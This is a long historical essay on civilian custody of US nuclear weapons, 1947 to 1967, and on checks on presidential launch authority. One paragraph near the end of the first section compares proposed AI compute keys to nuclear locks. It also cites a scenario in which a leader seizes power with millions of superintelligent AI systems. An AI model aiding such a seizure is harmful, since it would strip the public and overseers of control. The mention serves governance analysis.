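# Civilian custody of nuclear weapons and checks on presidential launch authority

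## Holding a weapon, unlocking it and ordering its use

The president of the United States can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement, a power known as sole authority. Advisers may object, but neither the armed forces nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sole authority rests largely on policy tradition, backed by the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, as Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists.

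From January 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the nuclear bombs, and the armed forces could get them only on the president's direction. The military took them over in stages and received the last of the finished weapons under an agreement of March 1967. Meanwhile engineers fitted coded locks to some weapons, allied governments gained a role in firing others, and the services wrote launch procedures that no one person can complete. These arrangements, which people tend to group together as checks on nuclear use, check different things, and some were never meant to restrain a president.

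### Three powers over one weapon

Custody means physical possession and the duties that come with it. In May 1948 the Military Liaison Committee, the policy channel between the armed forces and the Commission, listed those duties as accounting for weapons and their parts, guarding, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for training and scientific study. The list, reproduced in the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), includes no duty related to detonating a weapon or deciding when to detonate one.

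Arming a nuclear weapon takes all its parts, people who know how to put them together and, if the weapon has a lock, the code. The right to order its use is separate and comes from rules, which also give other people a duty to carry out the order.

In a simple hypothetical case, a bomb sits in a bunker on an air base. A sergeant's detachment guards it and has the key to the bunker door. The bomb has a coded lock, and a duty officer at a headquarters several hundred miles away keeps the code in a safe. Neither man can start a war with the bomb on his own, because the sergeant lacks the code and the officer lacks the bomb. The president, in Washington, has neither, but if the president orders the bomb's use, the officer will send the code and the sergeant will open the door.

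Some real arrangements were just as divided. In January 1969, state National Guard units manned more than half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States, including sites with nuclear-armed Nike Hercules missiles. The guardsmen could not have custody of the warheads because they were not employees of the Department of Defense. According to the department's history, a separate federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead. The North American air defence command had operational control of the missile crews. By Knight-Boyle's account, its commander had standing permission from the 1960s until 1992 to use low-yield weapons against an attack, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders.

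Holding a weapon can also give someone the power to use it. The first atomic bombs had no locks, and the historian Richard Rhodes, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, concluded that whoever possessed them could detonate them, which is a little too strong for the earliest years. When President Harry Truman asked about the stockpile in April 1947, there were about 13 bombs, none assembled, and no competent teams to assemble them. Once the armed forces had trained such teams, the surest way to keep an officer from using a bomb was to keep it away from him, so the first arguments about control were about storage.

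The president carries a card with codes that identify the president to officers at the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service. These codes do not unlock weapons, though everyday talk of "the nuclear codes" confuses unlocking a weapon with having the right to order its use. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card still in the trousers, and the FBI later recovered it from a hospital bin. Reagan still had the right to order a strike while the card was missing, but he had lost the usual means of quickly proving that an order was his.

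### The institutions and the main dates

Five institutions appear throughout the history.

- **The president** is commander in chief and alone can order nuclear use.
- **The Atomic Energy Commission** had five civilian members, whom the president appointed. It took over the wartime bomb project's plants, laboratories and weapons. Congress divided its functions in 1974, and most of them passed in 1977 to the Department of Energy, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016) recounts.
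- **The Department of Defense** grew out of a 1947 law that put the Army, Navy and Air Force under one secretary.
- **The Joint Chiefs of Staff** are the senior officers of the armed services. They advise the president, and their chairman is outside the chain of command for a launch.
- **The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy** was Congress's own watchdog over the atomic programme, with members from both houses.

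A bomb that passed from the Commission to the Department of Defense still had a civilian at the top of the organisation that held it. The 1947 law required the secretary of defense to come from civilian life and barred anyone who had been a serving regular officer in the previous ten years. But after the transfer, the people who guarded the bomb worked for the same department as the people who would drop it.

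| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 August 1945 | General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, writes that a third bomb must not be released over Japan without the president's express authority | Knight-Boyle |
| January 1947 | The Atomic Energy Commission takes over the Army's atomic programme | National Museum of Nuclear Science & History |
| 16 September 1948 | The National Security Council adopts the conclusions of a paper, NSC-30, that leave the decision on use to the president | Knight-Boyle |
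| 1950 | Truman lets the military hold non-nuclear bomb assemblies overseas; the nuclear components, the removable fissile cores, stay with the Commission | Department of Defense |
| 1951 | Truman orders the first transfer of nuclear components to the military, for Guam | Department of Defense |
| 1959 | President Dwight Eisenhower gives the military custody of every weapon already dispersed to it, about 82% of the stockpile | Department of Defense |
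| March 1967 | The Commission and the Department of Defense sign the agreement that transfers all remaining finished weapons | Department of Defense |
| November 2024 | The Department of Defense reports to Congress that the president remains the sole authority for nuclear use | Knight-Boyle |

The decision to use nuclear weapons rested with the president by 1948, but transferring the weapons to the military took until 1967. For most of those years, the authority to order their use and possession of them changed separately, so a change in one is little evidence of a change in the other.

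### Always and never

The usual argument against locking nuclear weapons up as tightly as possible is what Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, called the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always be usable when the proper authority orders it, even after a devastating attack, but must never go off by accident or without authority. Feaver (2017) set out the dilemma in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, presented at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in November 2017. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*, this was the first congressional committee meeting on the subject since 1976.

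The "always" half follows from deterrence. An enemy that believes a clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable has a reason to strike early in a crisis. So the United States spends heavily on communications that can survive an attack and on training every level of command to respond. The fear is that the system will "fail impotent," meaning that the order goes out and nothing happens. The "never" half follows from the damage that even one explosion could do, both directly and by setting off a wider war. Feaver's examples of protection against this include coded locks, authentication procedures to prove that an order comes from the person entitled to give it, and sensors that block a detonation unless the warhead has gone through the spin, gravity and altitude changes of a real flight.

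A measure that serves one aim can damage the other. A coded lock stops a soldier who has no orders, but it also stops one who has valid orders if the headquarters holding the code has been destroyed. Predelegation, permission given in advance for commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, has the opposite fault. Eisenhower granted such permissions in the 1950s because warning was poor and a message from Washington might arrive too late. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative.

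Some spending eases this trade-off, however, by advancing both aims. Later presidents cut back predelegation, and Knight-Boyle attributes part of their freedom to do so to better early warning and better command and control. A president who can reach the forces in minutes has less need to give permission in advance.

Other writers use the dilemma to compare countries. A paper by Vipin Narang for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) distinguishes positive control, which serves "always", from negative control, which serves "never". It also distinguishes assertive systems, in which leaders keep the ability to use weapons to themselves, from delegative ones, in which they pass it down. States may shift from one system to the other as a crisis deepens, so judging a lock or custody rule means considering that the arrangement in force in calm times may not be in force at the height of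 a crisis. Arceneaux, in an essay on crisis stability, argues that delegating early creates its own dangers.

A check may not work as designed. Feaver distinguishes hardware (the lock), software (the rules on who has the code and who may pass it on) and "wetware" (the people who have to follow the rules). Past reviews of the American system found more faults in the rules and the people than in the equipment. They also found what Feaver calls the paradox of control. The more tightly leaders control their subordinates, even to the point where the subordinates might be unable to do their jobs, the more reason the subordinates have to find workarounds, which the leaders may not know about or understand. For instance, a commander who doubts that a code would reach him in wartime has a motive to want it kept nearby, which would weaken the lock in practice without changing its formal design.

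A reckless order from a sitting president falls outside the dilemma almost by definition. "Never" means never without proper authority, and under sole authority an order from the president has it. The order therefore falls on the "always" side, among those the system exists to carry out. Feaver does ask whether a president would weigh the consequences wisely, whether advisers could give counsel in time, and whether officers would recognise an order as legal. Locks and codes cannot settle these questions, because they concern people's judgement.

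### Whom a check is supposed to stop

A check can look strong or useless depending on whom one imagines on the other side of it. Five cases are worth keeping apart.

Fences and guards protect against thieves and terrorist groups, who have no weapon but may steal one. Coded locks also protect against them, because they do not have the code.

An allied government may already have American nuclear weapons on its soil, along with its own aircraft and trained pilots to deliver them, which would make it much easier for that government to use one. The worry is that it will decide to do so in an emergency of its own, when the United States does not want the weapon used. The guards at the base could do little if the host country's army surrounded it.

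A rogue officer already has training, access and the trust of colleagues, and lacks only a valid order. The authentication of orders is meant to stop him, as is the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to handle a weapon or carry out a launch step alone.

The military as an institution poses a different problem from a rogue officer, because it can weaken civilian control without anyone disobeying an order or breaking a rule. In the debate over the 1946 law that created the Commission, some supporters of civilian control feared that the armed forces, with their authoritarian training, would not respond enough to the public will. *Guarding the guardians*, Feaver's earlier study of civilian control, points to decisions such as where to deploy a weapon and at what state of alert. An organisation that makes these decisions and also writes the war plans can narrow a president's choices. A two-person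 rule does not prevent this, since the organisation supplies both people.

The last of the five is the head of government. Authentication confirms that a president who orders a strike is the president, so the order goes through. The people with the codes, if they follow the rules, release them. Stopping a president therefore requires someone with the right to refuse, someone who refuses without that right, or weapons that are physically out of reach. The question for each check, from the Commission's vaults onward, is which of the five it could stop.

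The question now also arises in AI governance. A compute key is a proposed legal or cryptographic approval that a large cluster of AI chips would need in order to run, or to run certain work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares one version, a "start switch" for large training runs that several parties would share, with the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Advanced chips, like bombs, are physical things that a government can find, count and withhold, which makes the comparison appealing. But one danger that might justify such a key is that a leader could use AI to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a single person doing so with the help of millions of superintelligent AI systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists abuse by authoritarian governments among the risks of centralizing control over compute.

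## Civilian custody under the Atomic Energy Commission, 1947 to 1950

Congress settled who would hold the bomb by dropping one bill and passing another. The May-Johnson bill of autumn 1945 would have put the wartime project under a part-time board with a full-time administrator and deputy. The Department of Defense history records that serving officers could have sat on the board and filled both full-time posts. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the two administrators would normally have been civilians, but a president who declared a threat to security could have appointed officers instead. Critics saw this as a way for the military to keep its influence. The bill moved quickly in the House but stalled in the Senate.

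Opponents of the May-Johnson bill called it a military bill, which the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, considers not entirely true. They feared that a weapons programme under the armed forces would start an unthinking arms race, pre-empt democratic decisions and make life unpleasant for scientists. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill, which provided for five full-time commissioners, became the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, or McMahon Act.

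The armed forces kept a role in the new system. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who wanted no "single closed door" between the military and the programme, won an amendment that created the Military Liaison Committee. The Commission had to consult this committee on every matter the committee thought had a military side, including the storage and use of bombs. The director of the Commission's weapons division also had to be a member of the armed forces.

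### What the 1946 Act says

Section 9 of the US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required the president to transfer to the Commission all atomic weapons and their parts, along with the project's plants, materials and technical records. Truman did so by executive order on 31 December 1946. The Act also made the Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and barred anyone from making, acquiring or transferring an atomic weapon without its authorisation. The Commission itself could build bombs only with the president's express consent, given at least once a year.

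Under section 6(a), the president "from time to time may direct the Commission" to hand fissionable material or weapons over to the military for any use the president thinks national defence requires. The word "direct" makes this an order. The president alone judges the need, and the section does not require the president to declare an emergency or tell Congress. It also sets no limit on quantity, so one order could have covered the whole stockpile. The same power survives in current law at *42 USC 2121*.

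Section 6(a) is about delivering weapons. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a page on the launch-authority website The President and the Bomb, points out that people often cite the Act as the only statutory basis for the president's power to launch, although it contains nothing about using nuclear weapons. Truman read the Act more broadly and said publicly that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atomic bomb". Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a 1975 study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, reports that officials took section 6(a) as a special grant of authority over use. It adds that the grant could seem redundant, since a commander in chief already had that authority.

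The Act let the president define the purpose for which the armed forces received a bomb but did not require the president's approval each time they used one, a gap that Knight-Boyle points out. After a delivery, any further control had to come from the president's orders as commander in chief.

The commissioners' ability to resist pressure depended partly on their terms of service. The president appointed all five, with the Senate's consent, and chose the chairman. The Act does not explicitly require them to be civilians, but it forbids them any other employment, which excluded serving officers but not retired ones. A president could remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Act lists no other grounds. On its face, the Act therefore protected commissioners from being dismissed just for giving unwelcome advice.

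That protection had limits. The first commissioners had terms of only two years. Later terms ran for five, staggered at the start so that one seat would open each year, so a president could, over time, change the Commission's majority without dismissing anyone. The president also settled disputes between the Commission and the armed forces. If the Military Liaison Committee objected to a Commission action, it could go to the secretary of war or of the navy, and either could take the matter to the president, "whose decision shall be final".

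### Custody in practice

The stockpile the Commission took over, about 13 unassembled bombs in April 1947, was close to useless in an emergency. Wellerstein estimates that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have taken at least weeks to launch. The armed forces did not have bomb casings to practise with. The casings counted as restricted data, and seeing one required a clearance that involved a full FBI investigation.

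In January 1947 the services set up a joint unit, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, for the military side of atomic work. Its main base was Sandia, near Albuquerque, New Mexico, where it trained the teams that would assemble bombs. Wainstein explains that the unit was responsible for the weapons' security from the beginning, even though the Commission had custody. The Commission's stockpile grew to 56 weapons in 1948 and 169 in 1949, while the Department of Defense still had none.

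As the number of weapons grew, the military took on a larger share of the six custody duties that the Military Liaison Committee had listed in May 1948. A year later the Commission and the Special Weapons Project signed an agreement dividing the work at the storage sites. Under this arrangement, according to the Department of Defense history, the Commission had 11 people at one permanent site, code-named Baker, and the military had about 500: two assembly teams of 77 each, another 140 to 150 technical and administrative staff, and about 200 guards.

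Military personnel at Baker therefore protected, inspected, and maintained the bombs, and trained with them. They worked on both nuclear and non-nuclear parts under the Commission's supervision. The same was true at every other storage site. The Commission did not have the staff to do this work alone and had no plan for any other arrangement. According to Wainstein, its chairman told the Military Liaison Committee in March 1951 that Commission custody had become an empty concept because the military was already doing so much of the work.

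Civilian custody also depended on a plan for ending it at short notice. In mid-April 1948 Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, reported that arrangements for an emergency transfer were complete, and over the next few years the two sides rehearsed and revised them. Wainstein sets out the steps in a version from 1953:

1. The president issues a directive.
2. The Commission and the Department of Defense notify their main field offices.
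3. The field offices notify the storage sites.
4. At each site the Commission's custodian hands the weapons to the service that runs the site.

The Commission estimated that the president's order would reach a storage site twelve minutes after his decision. Roger Kyes, the deputy secretary of defense, thought this estimate would hold only under ideal conditions, since many people in scattered places would have to be notified during an emergency. The Commission did not decide at any step whether the transfer should go ahead.

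In 1948, though, the handover was probably a small part of the delay. That spring, war planners could count on only two assembly teams, each of which would need 24 to 36 hours per bomb. General George Kenney, head of the Air Force's long-range bomber force, Strategic Air Command, warned that it would take up to five days before even one loaded bomber could take off. His remedies included Air Force control of the stockpile, but also simpler bombs, more bombs and more assembly teams.

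### The dispute of 1948

The armed services had asked to store some of the bombs before the Commission began operating. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, told the Commission that the armed forces could be ready at all times only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons". David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, replied to another member of the committee that only the president could change the arrangement. He also doubted that instant access would help people who had no experience of handling, storing or maintaining a bomb. That objection was partly circular, because the services could gain little experience without more access.

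The Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 made the question of custody urgent, and the Commission and the military met in New Mexico in the last week of May to debate it. Norris Bradbury, director of the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, presented the Commission's technical case. He argued that the bombs were complicated and needed constant inspection, testing and maintenance. Skilled people doing this work would keep the bombs reliable and also notice possible improvements, which would inform the design of new weapons. Bradbury did not believe the military could become qualified to identify those improvements. He therefore wanted custody to stay with the civilians who had the skills, and the two sides to work out a good procedure for emergencies.

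General Kenneth Nichols, the new head of the Special Weapons Project, replied that the weapons had to be under a single military command, and that men who would use a bomb in battle must already have handled, assembled and repaired one. In a memorandum he drafted afterwards, he argued that unity of command required military control of the weapons. The president, he wrote, is responsible for the country's defence and acts through a chain of command that should run unbroken down to the units that fight. A force cannot fight without its weapons, so the same chain should control them. If two authorities control one function, something essential may go undone, even with goodwill on both sides, because each is unsure what the other is doing. Planners also need to know exactly where the weapons are and what condition they are in.

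The memorandum makes a strong argument about readiness. Its reasons for a transfer concern the danger of a failure to act, the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, and do not address the unauthorized use of a bomb.

Donald Carpenter, a former arms-company executive who had replaced Brereton, thought a compromise was possible. The military had shown that it could handle every part of custody except research, so it could take the bombs and give the Commission access to them for study. This was a fair answer to Bradbury, whose argument could hold only until soldiers had learned the work. By 1950, according to the Department of Defense history, nobody doubted the soldiers' competence at inspection and maintenance, because they were already doing both.

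Lilienthal refused the compromise on 18 June, apparently more for political than for technical reasons. He held that the bomb was unlike any other weapon because its use would affect the country's relations with the rest of the world. He also thought the Commission's founding law bore on the president's constitutional position, so the choice called for more than a commander's judgement about efficiency. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, finds two further motives in Lilienthal's journals. He believed the military was far too eager to use the bomb, and he wanted to protect a young agency's independence. There was also a suspicion that the services were using custody to force a decision on whether, when and against what the United States would use the bomb. The suspicion had some basis, because in May, according to Wellerstein, Secretary of the Army Kenneth Royall had asked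 for a high-level decision on use and had suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might give the authorisation themselves.

A week later Lilienthal conceded that the Commission could not keep custody of bombs at overseas bases. By then the Soviet Union had begun its blockade of Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but the bombs stayed in the United States.

Truman had largely made up his mind before the formal hearing. On 30 June he told his counsel, Clark Clifford, that while he was president he would oppose transferring custody of the weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission, and would release them only by specific order when they were needed. James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, raised the matter again on 15 July. Truman answered that he meant to keep the decision to use the bomb himself and would not leave the timing to "some dashing lieutenant colonel". Forrestal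 replied that nobody wanted to limit the president's freedom of action, and that he saw the question as whether to rely on an agency other than the user to make sure that the weapon would work.

Forrestal asked for custody of the weapons, but Truman answered about the authority to use them. His answer was still relevant in 1948, because an officer who had a bomb and a trained team needed no code from anyone else to use the bomb.

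The hearing took place at the White House on 21 July and lasted about a quarter of an hour. According to Forrestal's diary entry, *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), the military argued chiefly that the weapon's user needed to be familiar with it and that command should be unified. In their written case, the services added that they could store bombs closer to where they would need them, and that handling them would help research. They also admitted that they would need four months to prepare for custody, as Wainstein notes, so the transfer could not have helped much in the Berlin crisis that had prompted the request.

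In Lilienthal's account, which Wellerstein follows, the military side then damaged its own case. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the Air Force, compared the services to salesmen who learn from customers what is wrong with a product, and mentioned a scientist at Los Alamos who thought the country should not use the bomb. Truman said he didn't think the country should use it either, unless there was absolutely no choice. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," he said, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Royall complained that it made no sense to spend 98 percent of the atomic budget on weapons and then not use them. Lilienthal was on the winning side and his account makes his opponents look foolish, but Forrestal's drier entry supports the main point, that Truman meant to keep responsibility for the bomb's use.

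Two days later Truman told the cabinet that he was refusing the request. A public statement on 24 July called custody of atomic weapons a proper function of "the civil authorities". The formal reply to Forrestal gave four reasons: public policy, the close tie between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system, and the world situation.

Forrestal recorded that Truman privately gave another reason for the refusal, the coming presidential election, and said they could look at the question again afterwards. The election may explain the timing, but it does not explain the decision very well. Truman had told Clifford much the same thing in June, and in April 1949, after winning the election, he told the Commission's scientific advisers that the matter would stay decided as long as he had anything to do with it.

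Distrust of the services probably also played a part. In May 1948 Truman had called in the Joint Chiefs and given each of them written instructions containing a reprimand, because Forrestal could not get them to follow earlier ones. James Webb, the budget director, who was in the room, told Lilienthal that giving atomic bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was a terrible prospect. Wainstein thinks such quarrels may well have hardened Truman's view.

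### Whom the Commission could have stopped

Against one officer or a small group trying to use a weapon without authorization, the Commission's people were useful mainly because they could raise an alarm. A colonel at a storage site who decided to start a war in 1949 would have needed a core, a bomb assembly, a trained team for about a day, guards who ignored the work, and a bomber with a willing crew. Eleven civilians could not have held him off by force, but he would have had trouble hiding about a day's work from them, and they reported to an agency outside his chain of command.

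Civilian custody would have been little use if the whole military leadership had turned against the president. The guards and assembly teams at the sites answered to the service chiefs, who could have taken the bombs within hours. There is no evidence in the record that any of the chiefs considered this. They wanted to put weapons where their plans called for them, as military organisations ordinarily do, but civilian custody prevented them from moving bombs to a forward base, loading them on a carrier or holding them ready beside the aircraft without first going to the president. For example, the B-29s that flew to Europe in the summer of 1948 went without bombs.

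Civilian custody reduced readiness somewhat, and Wainstein describes planners who built a strategy around a weapon they did not hold and could not be sure of getting. Wellerstein suspects that a more casual attitude to the bomb in those years could have ended in disaster, which is plausible but impossible to test.

In each of these cases, the question went to Truman because the Commission held the bombs, and he decided it. The Commission had no vote, and under section 6(a) it could not lawfully refuse a direction to deliver them, whatever its members thought of the reasons. The general counsel of the Department of Defense wrote in April 1950 that the president could clearly order a transfer and that no law prevented the department from accepting one. The department had an interest in that conclusion, but the wording of the section supports it.

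The for-cause limit on removal would have given a defiant commissioner little protection. Disobeying a direction that the Act expressly allows looks like neglect of duty, though the Act does not define the term. The five commissioners could have argued, stalled for a few hours or resigned, but the soldiers at the storage sites were under the president's command.

Some people at the time believed that the law was stricter than it was. Symington's scientist at Los Alamos thought that it did not permit the military to have the bomb, which section 6(a) plainly contradicts. The commissioners came to expect a hearing before any transfer of nuclear components. That section gave them no basis for this, and Truman approved the first such transfer in April 1951 before he spoke to their chairman. Lilienthal never claimed a right to refuse a transfer. At the White House meeting, he read the delivery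 provision to Truman and said that a transfer would work if the president ordered one. Truman began ordering transfers in June 1950 under the same statute.

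## How the weapons passed to the military, 1950 to 1967

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the United States had about 1,000 nuclear weapons, and the Atomic Energy Commission held all but a few dozen. When he left office eight years later, the country had about 18,000, and the military held some 90 percent. Wellerstein, who gives these figures, points out that no single decision caused this change. By his figures, the Commission held more weapons in 1961, perhaps 1,800, than in 1953, but its custody mattered less because nearly every weapon added in between went to the armed forces.

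### Bombs without cores

The bombs of 1950 had a removable nuclear component, often called a capsule, that was inserted last. A bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without it, so a president could give the military the rest of the bomb and still keep them from using it as a nuclear weapon.

By the spring of 1950 the Military Liaison Committee wanted the armed forces to take over the non-nuclear parts, and the Commission was considering a staff study that recommended the same thing, according to the Department of Defense history. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project argued that its teams needed to assemble bombs for several days on end to prove they were fast enough for the war plans. On 14 June Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 non-nuclear assemblies of the Mark 4 bomb for training, while the Commission kept all the nuclear capsules.

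The Korean War began eleven days later. The Joint Chiefs asked to store non-nuclear assemblies in England, and Robert LeBaron, the liaison committee's chairman, persuaded the commissioners to support the request. The next day Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, and Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor at the Commission, took it to Truman, who agreed. The department's history dates LeBaron's meeting with the commissioners to 10 June, but it presents the request as a response to the war, so the meeting was more likely on 10 July. Twenty days after approving the request, Truman authorised more assemblies for Guam and for an aircraft carrier.

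These moves saved time and aircraft. In September 1948, as Wellerstein recounts, planners had told Truman that storing bombs in Britain would save ten days in an emergency. With the assemblies already at the bomber bases, only the capsules would have to cross the ocean, and a fast transport plane could carry them. The services now guarded and maintained the assemblies overseas, but an officer who wanted to use one without authority would have had no capsule for it, because the Commission kept the capsules in the United States until the president released them.

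### Complete weapons for Guam

In the spring of 1951 Dean somehow learned that the Joint Chiefs had asked Truman for a small number of nuclear components. He called the White House, and Truman saw him on the afternoon of 6 April. The president had already decided to approve the request. Dean left with the impression that Truman would include the Commission and the State Department in any discussion of using the weapons. The commissioners had expected to be heard beforehand, and they thought their duty to safeguard nuclear material covered even weapons in military hands.

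Truman named General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, as his personal representative for custody of the weapons. In late June the weapons went to an Air Force unit on Guam. For the first time since 1946, one service had the aircraft, the assemblies and the cores in the same place. Ten years later the Commission sent the White House a short history of custody, which survives with Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. The history quotes Dean calling the transfer the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" over part of the war reserve.

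Wellerstein's 2025 book on Truman offers a political reason for the decision. Truman had concluded that he must dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, the book argues that Truman gave the military a few weapons to show his support for it just as he was asserting his authority over its most famous general. The timing fits, because Truman dismissed MacArthur on 11 April, five days after he saw Dean. The theory would also explain why Truman, who had refused the services so firmly in 1948, gave way without consulting the Commission.

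The evidence for it can only be indirect, since the agreement Ross describes was unspoken. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he tries to be explicit about his interpretive leaps and does not consider his work definitive. Moreover, the Joint Chiefs were not pressing for everything they could get that spring, since they rejected as "untimely" a joint proposal from the liaison committee and the Commission to give the military enough capsules for all the assemblies already overseas.

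Wellerstein's *What You May Not Know About Truman* says that Truman largely denied the military access to the bomb. That is fair for complete weapons, since the military had few of them when he left office. But Truman also approved the rule that let his successor transfer thousands of weapons to the military.

### A formula with room to grow

The Joint Chiefs reopened the question in December 1951, arguing that divided responsibility for the stockpile harmed the country's interests. The Department of Defense's undated *Statement by the Acting Secretary of Defense on Transfer of Custody* makes the services' case most plainly. It requests custody of all completed weapons and begins by asserting that atomic weapons "are not basically different from other weapons", the opposite of what Truman had told the services in July 1948. It then criticizes duplicated work and, as Nichols had in 1948, divided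 authority.

Another objection in the statement is that coordinating with the Commission let people outside the military see sensitive information about war plans. This was a security risk, but for anyone who feared what the services might do with the bomb, it was also one of the main benefits of civilian custody, because somebody outside the chain of command knew where the weapons were going.

In May 1952 Dean sent the Commission's comments on the Joint Chiefs' views to James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council (Dean 1952). He wrote that most of what the chiefs wanted did not conflict with the Commission's responsibilities. He objected to some points, and asked for clearer wording where readers might think the chiefs were encroaching on the Council's role in advising the president about using nuclear weapons.

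On 10 September 1952 Truman approved a set of "concepts" that the Joint Chiefs had initiated. Under them the Department of Defense would have custody of all weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside the country "as may be needed to assure operational flexibility and military readiness". The Commission would keep the rest and have access to the military's weapons for technical purposes. The concepts reserved the decision on use to the president, who would authorise the secretary of defense to use the weapons under whatever conditions the president set.

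The phrase about readiness did not specify how many weapons the armed forces could hold. Under the concepts, civilians kept custody only of the weapons left after the armed forces had stated their needs, and those needs could grow with each new aircraft, missile or war plan. The president still had to approve each transfer, so the limit depended on how sceptical he was. Truman was fairly sceptical, and that year he told the secretary of defense that he would put non-nuclear assemblies abroad only in politically stable countries where American troops could protect them. He added that the amounts already authorised should be enough, if the services had not overstated how quickly they could transport the bombs.

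The department tried almost at once to go further. In the autumn it prepared a proposal for an executive order that would have transferred the entire stockpile and left the Commission to set standards, check quality and carry out major modifications. The secretary of defense consulted the secretary of state and Dean, then dropped the proposal as inadvisable for the time being.

Eisenhower approved the next transfer on 20 June 1953, with the Commission's agreement. It gave the military as many nuclear cores as it had non-nuclear assemblies at bases and on ships where the United States alone could decide on storage. No location could have more cores than assemblies. The first cores went to Guam and to carriers in the Atlantic and the Pacific. The argument for this step followed from the transfers of 1950, because assemblies abroad were useless unless cores were readily available. Truman had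 instead relied on fast aircraft to deliver the cores.

### Custody by explosive yield

By October 1954 the department's requests would have taken about 45 percent of the stockpile. Lewis Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman, suggested to Eisenhower that the weapons could go to military bases but stay in the Commission's custody. But the Commission as a body agreed with the secretary of defense that custody should pass to the military. On 1 December Eisenhower approved the plan and the principle that weapons would go wherever military readiness required.

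Eisenhower meant to control the number of weapons transferred himself, in separate orders "from time to time". Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, told the Joint Chiefs only that transfers beyond the current schedule would need further approval. According to the department's history, the two differed in meaning, but there is no sign that anyone argued about it.

The Commission objected to giving up thermonuclear weapons, with some success. On 29 August 1955 Eisenhower decided that weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, would stay in the Commission's custody even at military bases. Under interim rules that the two agencies agreed on in September, the Commission posted a small detachment to each base. The capsules stayed in compartments that the Commission controlled, and nobody could insert one unless the custodian approved and was present.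 The detachments relied largely on military networks to communicate with their own headquarters.

This was probably the strongest form of civilian custody ever used at an operational base. An officer who wanted to arm a high-yield bomb without orders had to get past a civilian who stood beside the weapon and did not work for the military. But a president could release the capsules at any time by activating the emergency transfer plan.

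The full arrangement lasted less than a year. The Joint Chiefs complained in February 1956 that it slowed the forces down, and in April Wilson explained the difficulty to Strauss. With the current designs, the capsule had to be in the bomb's insertion mechanism before crews loaded the bomb on an aircraft. If a base had to send its bombers away during an alert, they would leave with incomplete weapons and have to land again before attacking. Wilson also disliked having civilians on warships. He wrote that their presence, however good their cover story, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying.

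His remedy was to let military commanders act as the Commission's custodians, since they would obey its restrictions as faithfully as civilians. The Commission agreed to this for ships and transport on 4 June 1956, and Eisenhower extended it to every base with high-yield weapons in February 1957. As the Commission's representative, the commanding officer of a bomber base or ship now answered to it for the custody of weapons that his own crews would deliver. He might well have refused an improper request from a subordinate, but he could hardly have served as an outside check on himself or on the service that employed and promoted him.

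### The certificates of 1956

A practice alert in June 1955 showed that the weapons still held by the Atomic Energy Commission might reach the forces too late in a war. On 4 April 1956 Eisenhower ordered that these weapons be transferred automatically in an emergency, and the Commission and the Department of Defense set out the procedure in their *Memorandum of Understanding for the Transfer of Atomic Weapons* (1956).

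Three kinds of event counted as a "Defense Emergency": a major communist attack on American forces overseas or on allied forces, an open attack of any type on the United States, and certain air-defence alerts. Seven senior commanders, from Alaska to the Far East, or any higher authority could declare an emergency. At each storage site, the local commander or his representative then filled in a one-page certificate that named whoever had declared the emergency and gave a secret code word. If the code word matched the one the Commission's custodian knew, he had to release all finished weapons at once.

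Air-defence alerts had a separate form with no code word, because the Department of Defense thought that sending one would slow the air-defence commander's established procedures. The custodian therefore had to release the weapons on the local commander's signature alone. On paper, the code word would have stopped an officer who invented an attack, but not one who falsely certified an air-defence alert. The custodian might have telephoned to check, although the memorandum did not tell him to.

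Under the certificates, a transfer began with a commander's declaration instead of the president's directive required in earlier plans. The president and the Commission's chairman received a report that the transfer was under way. Civilian custody had brought questions to the president, and the certificates removed that benefit in the kind of crisis where it might have mattered most. They did not authorize anyone to use a weapon, but Eisenhower was also beginning to delegate that authority separately.

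According to the Commission's own history, the paper that Belk forwarded, the spring 1956 decision ended any concerted effort by the Commission to invoke the principle of civilian control.

### The last tenth

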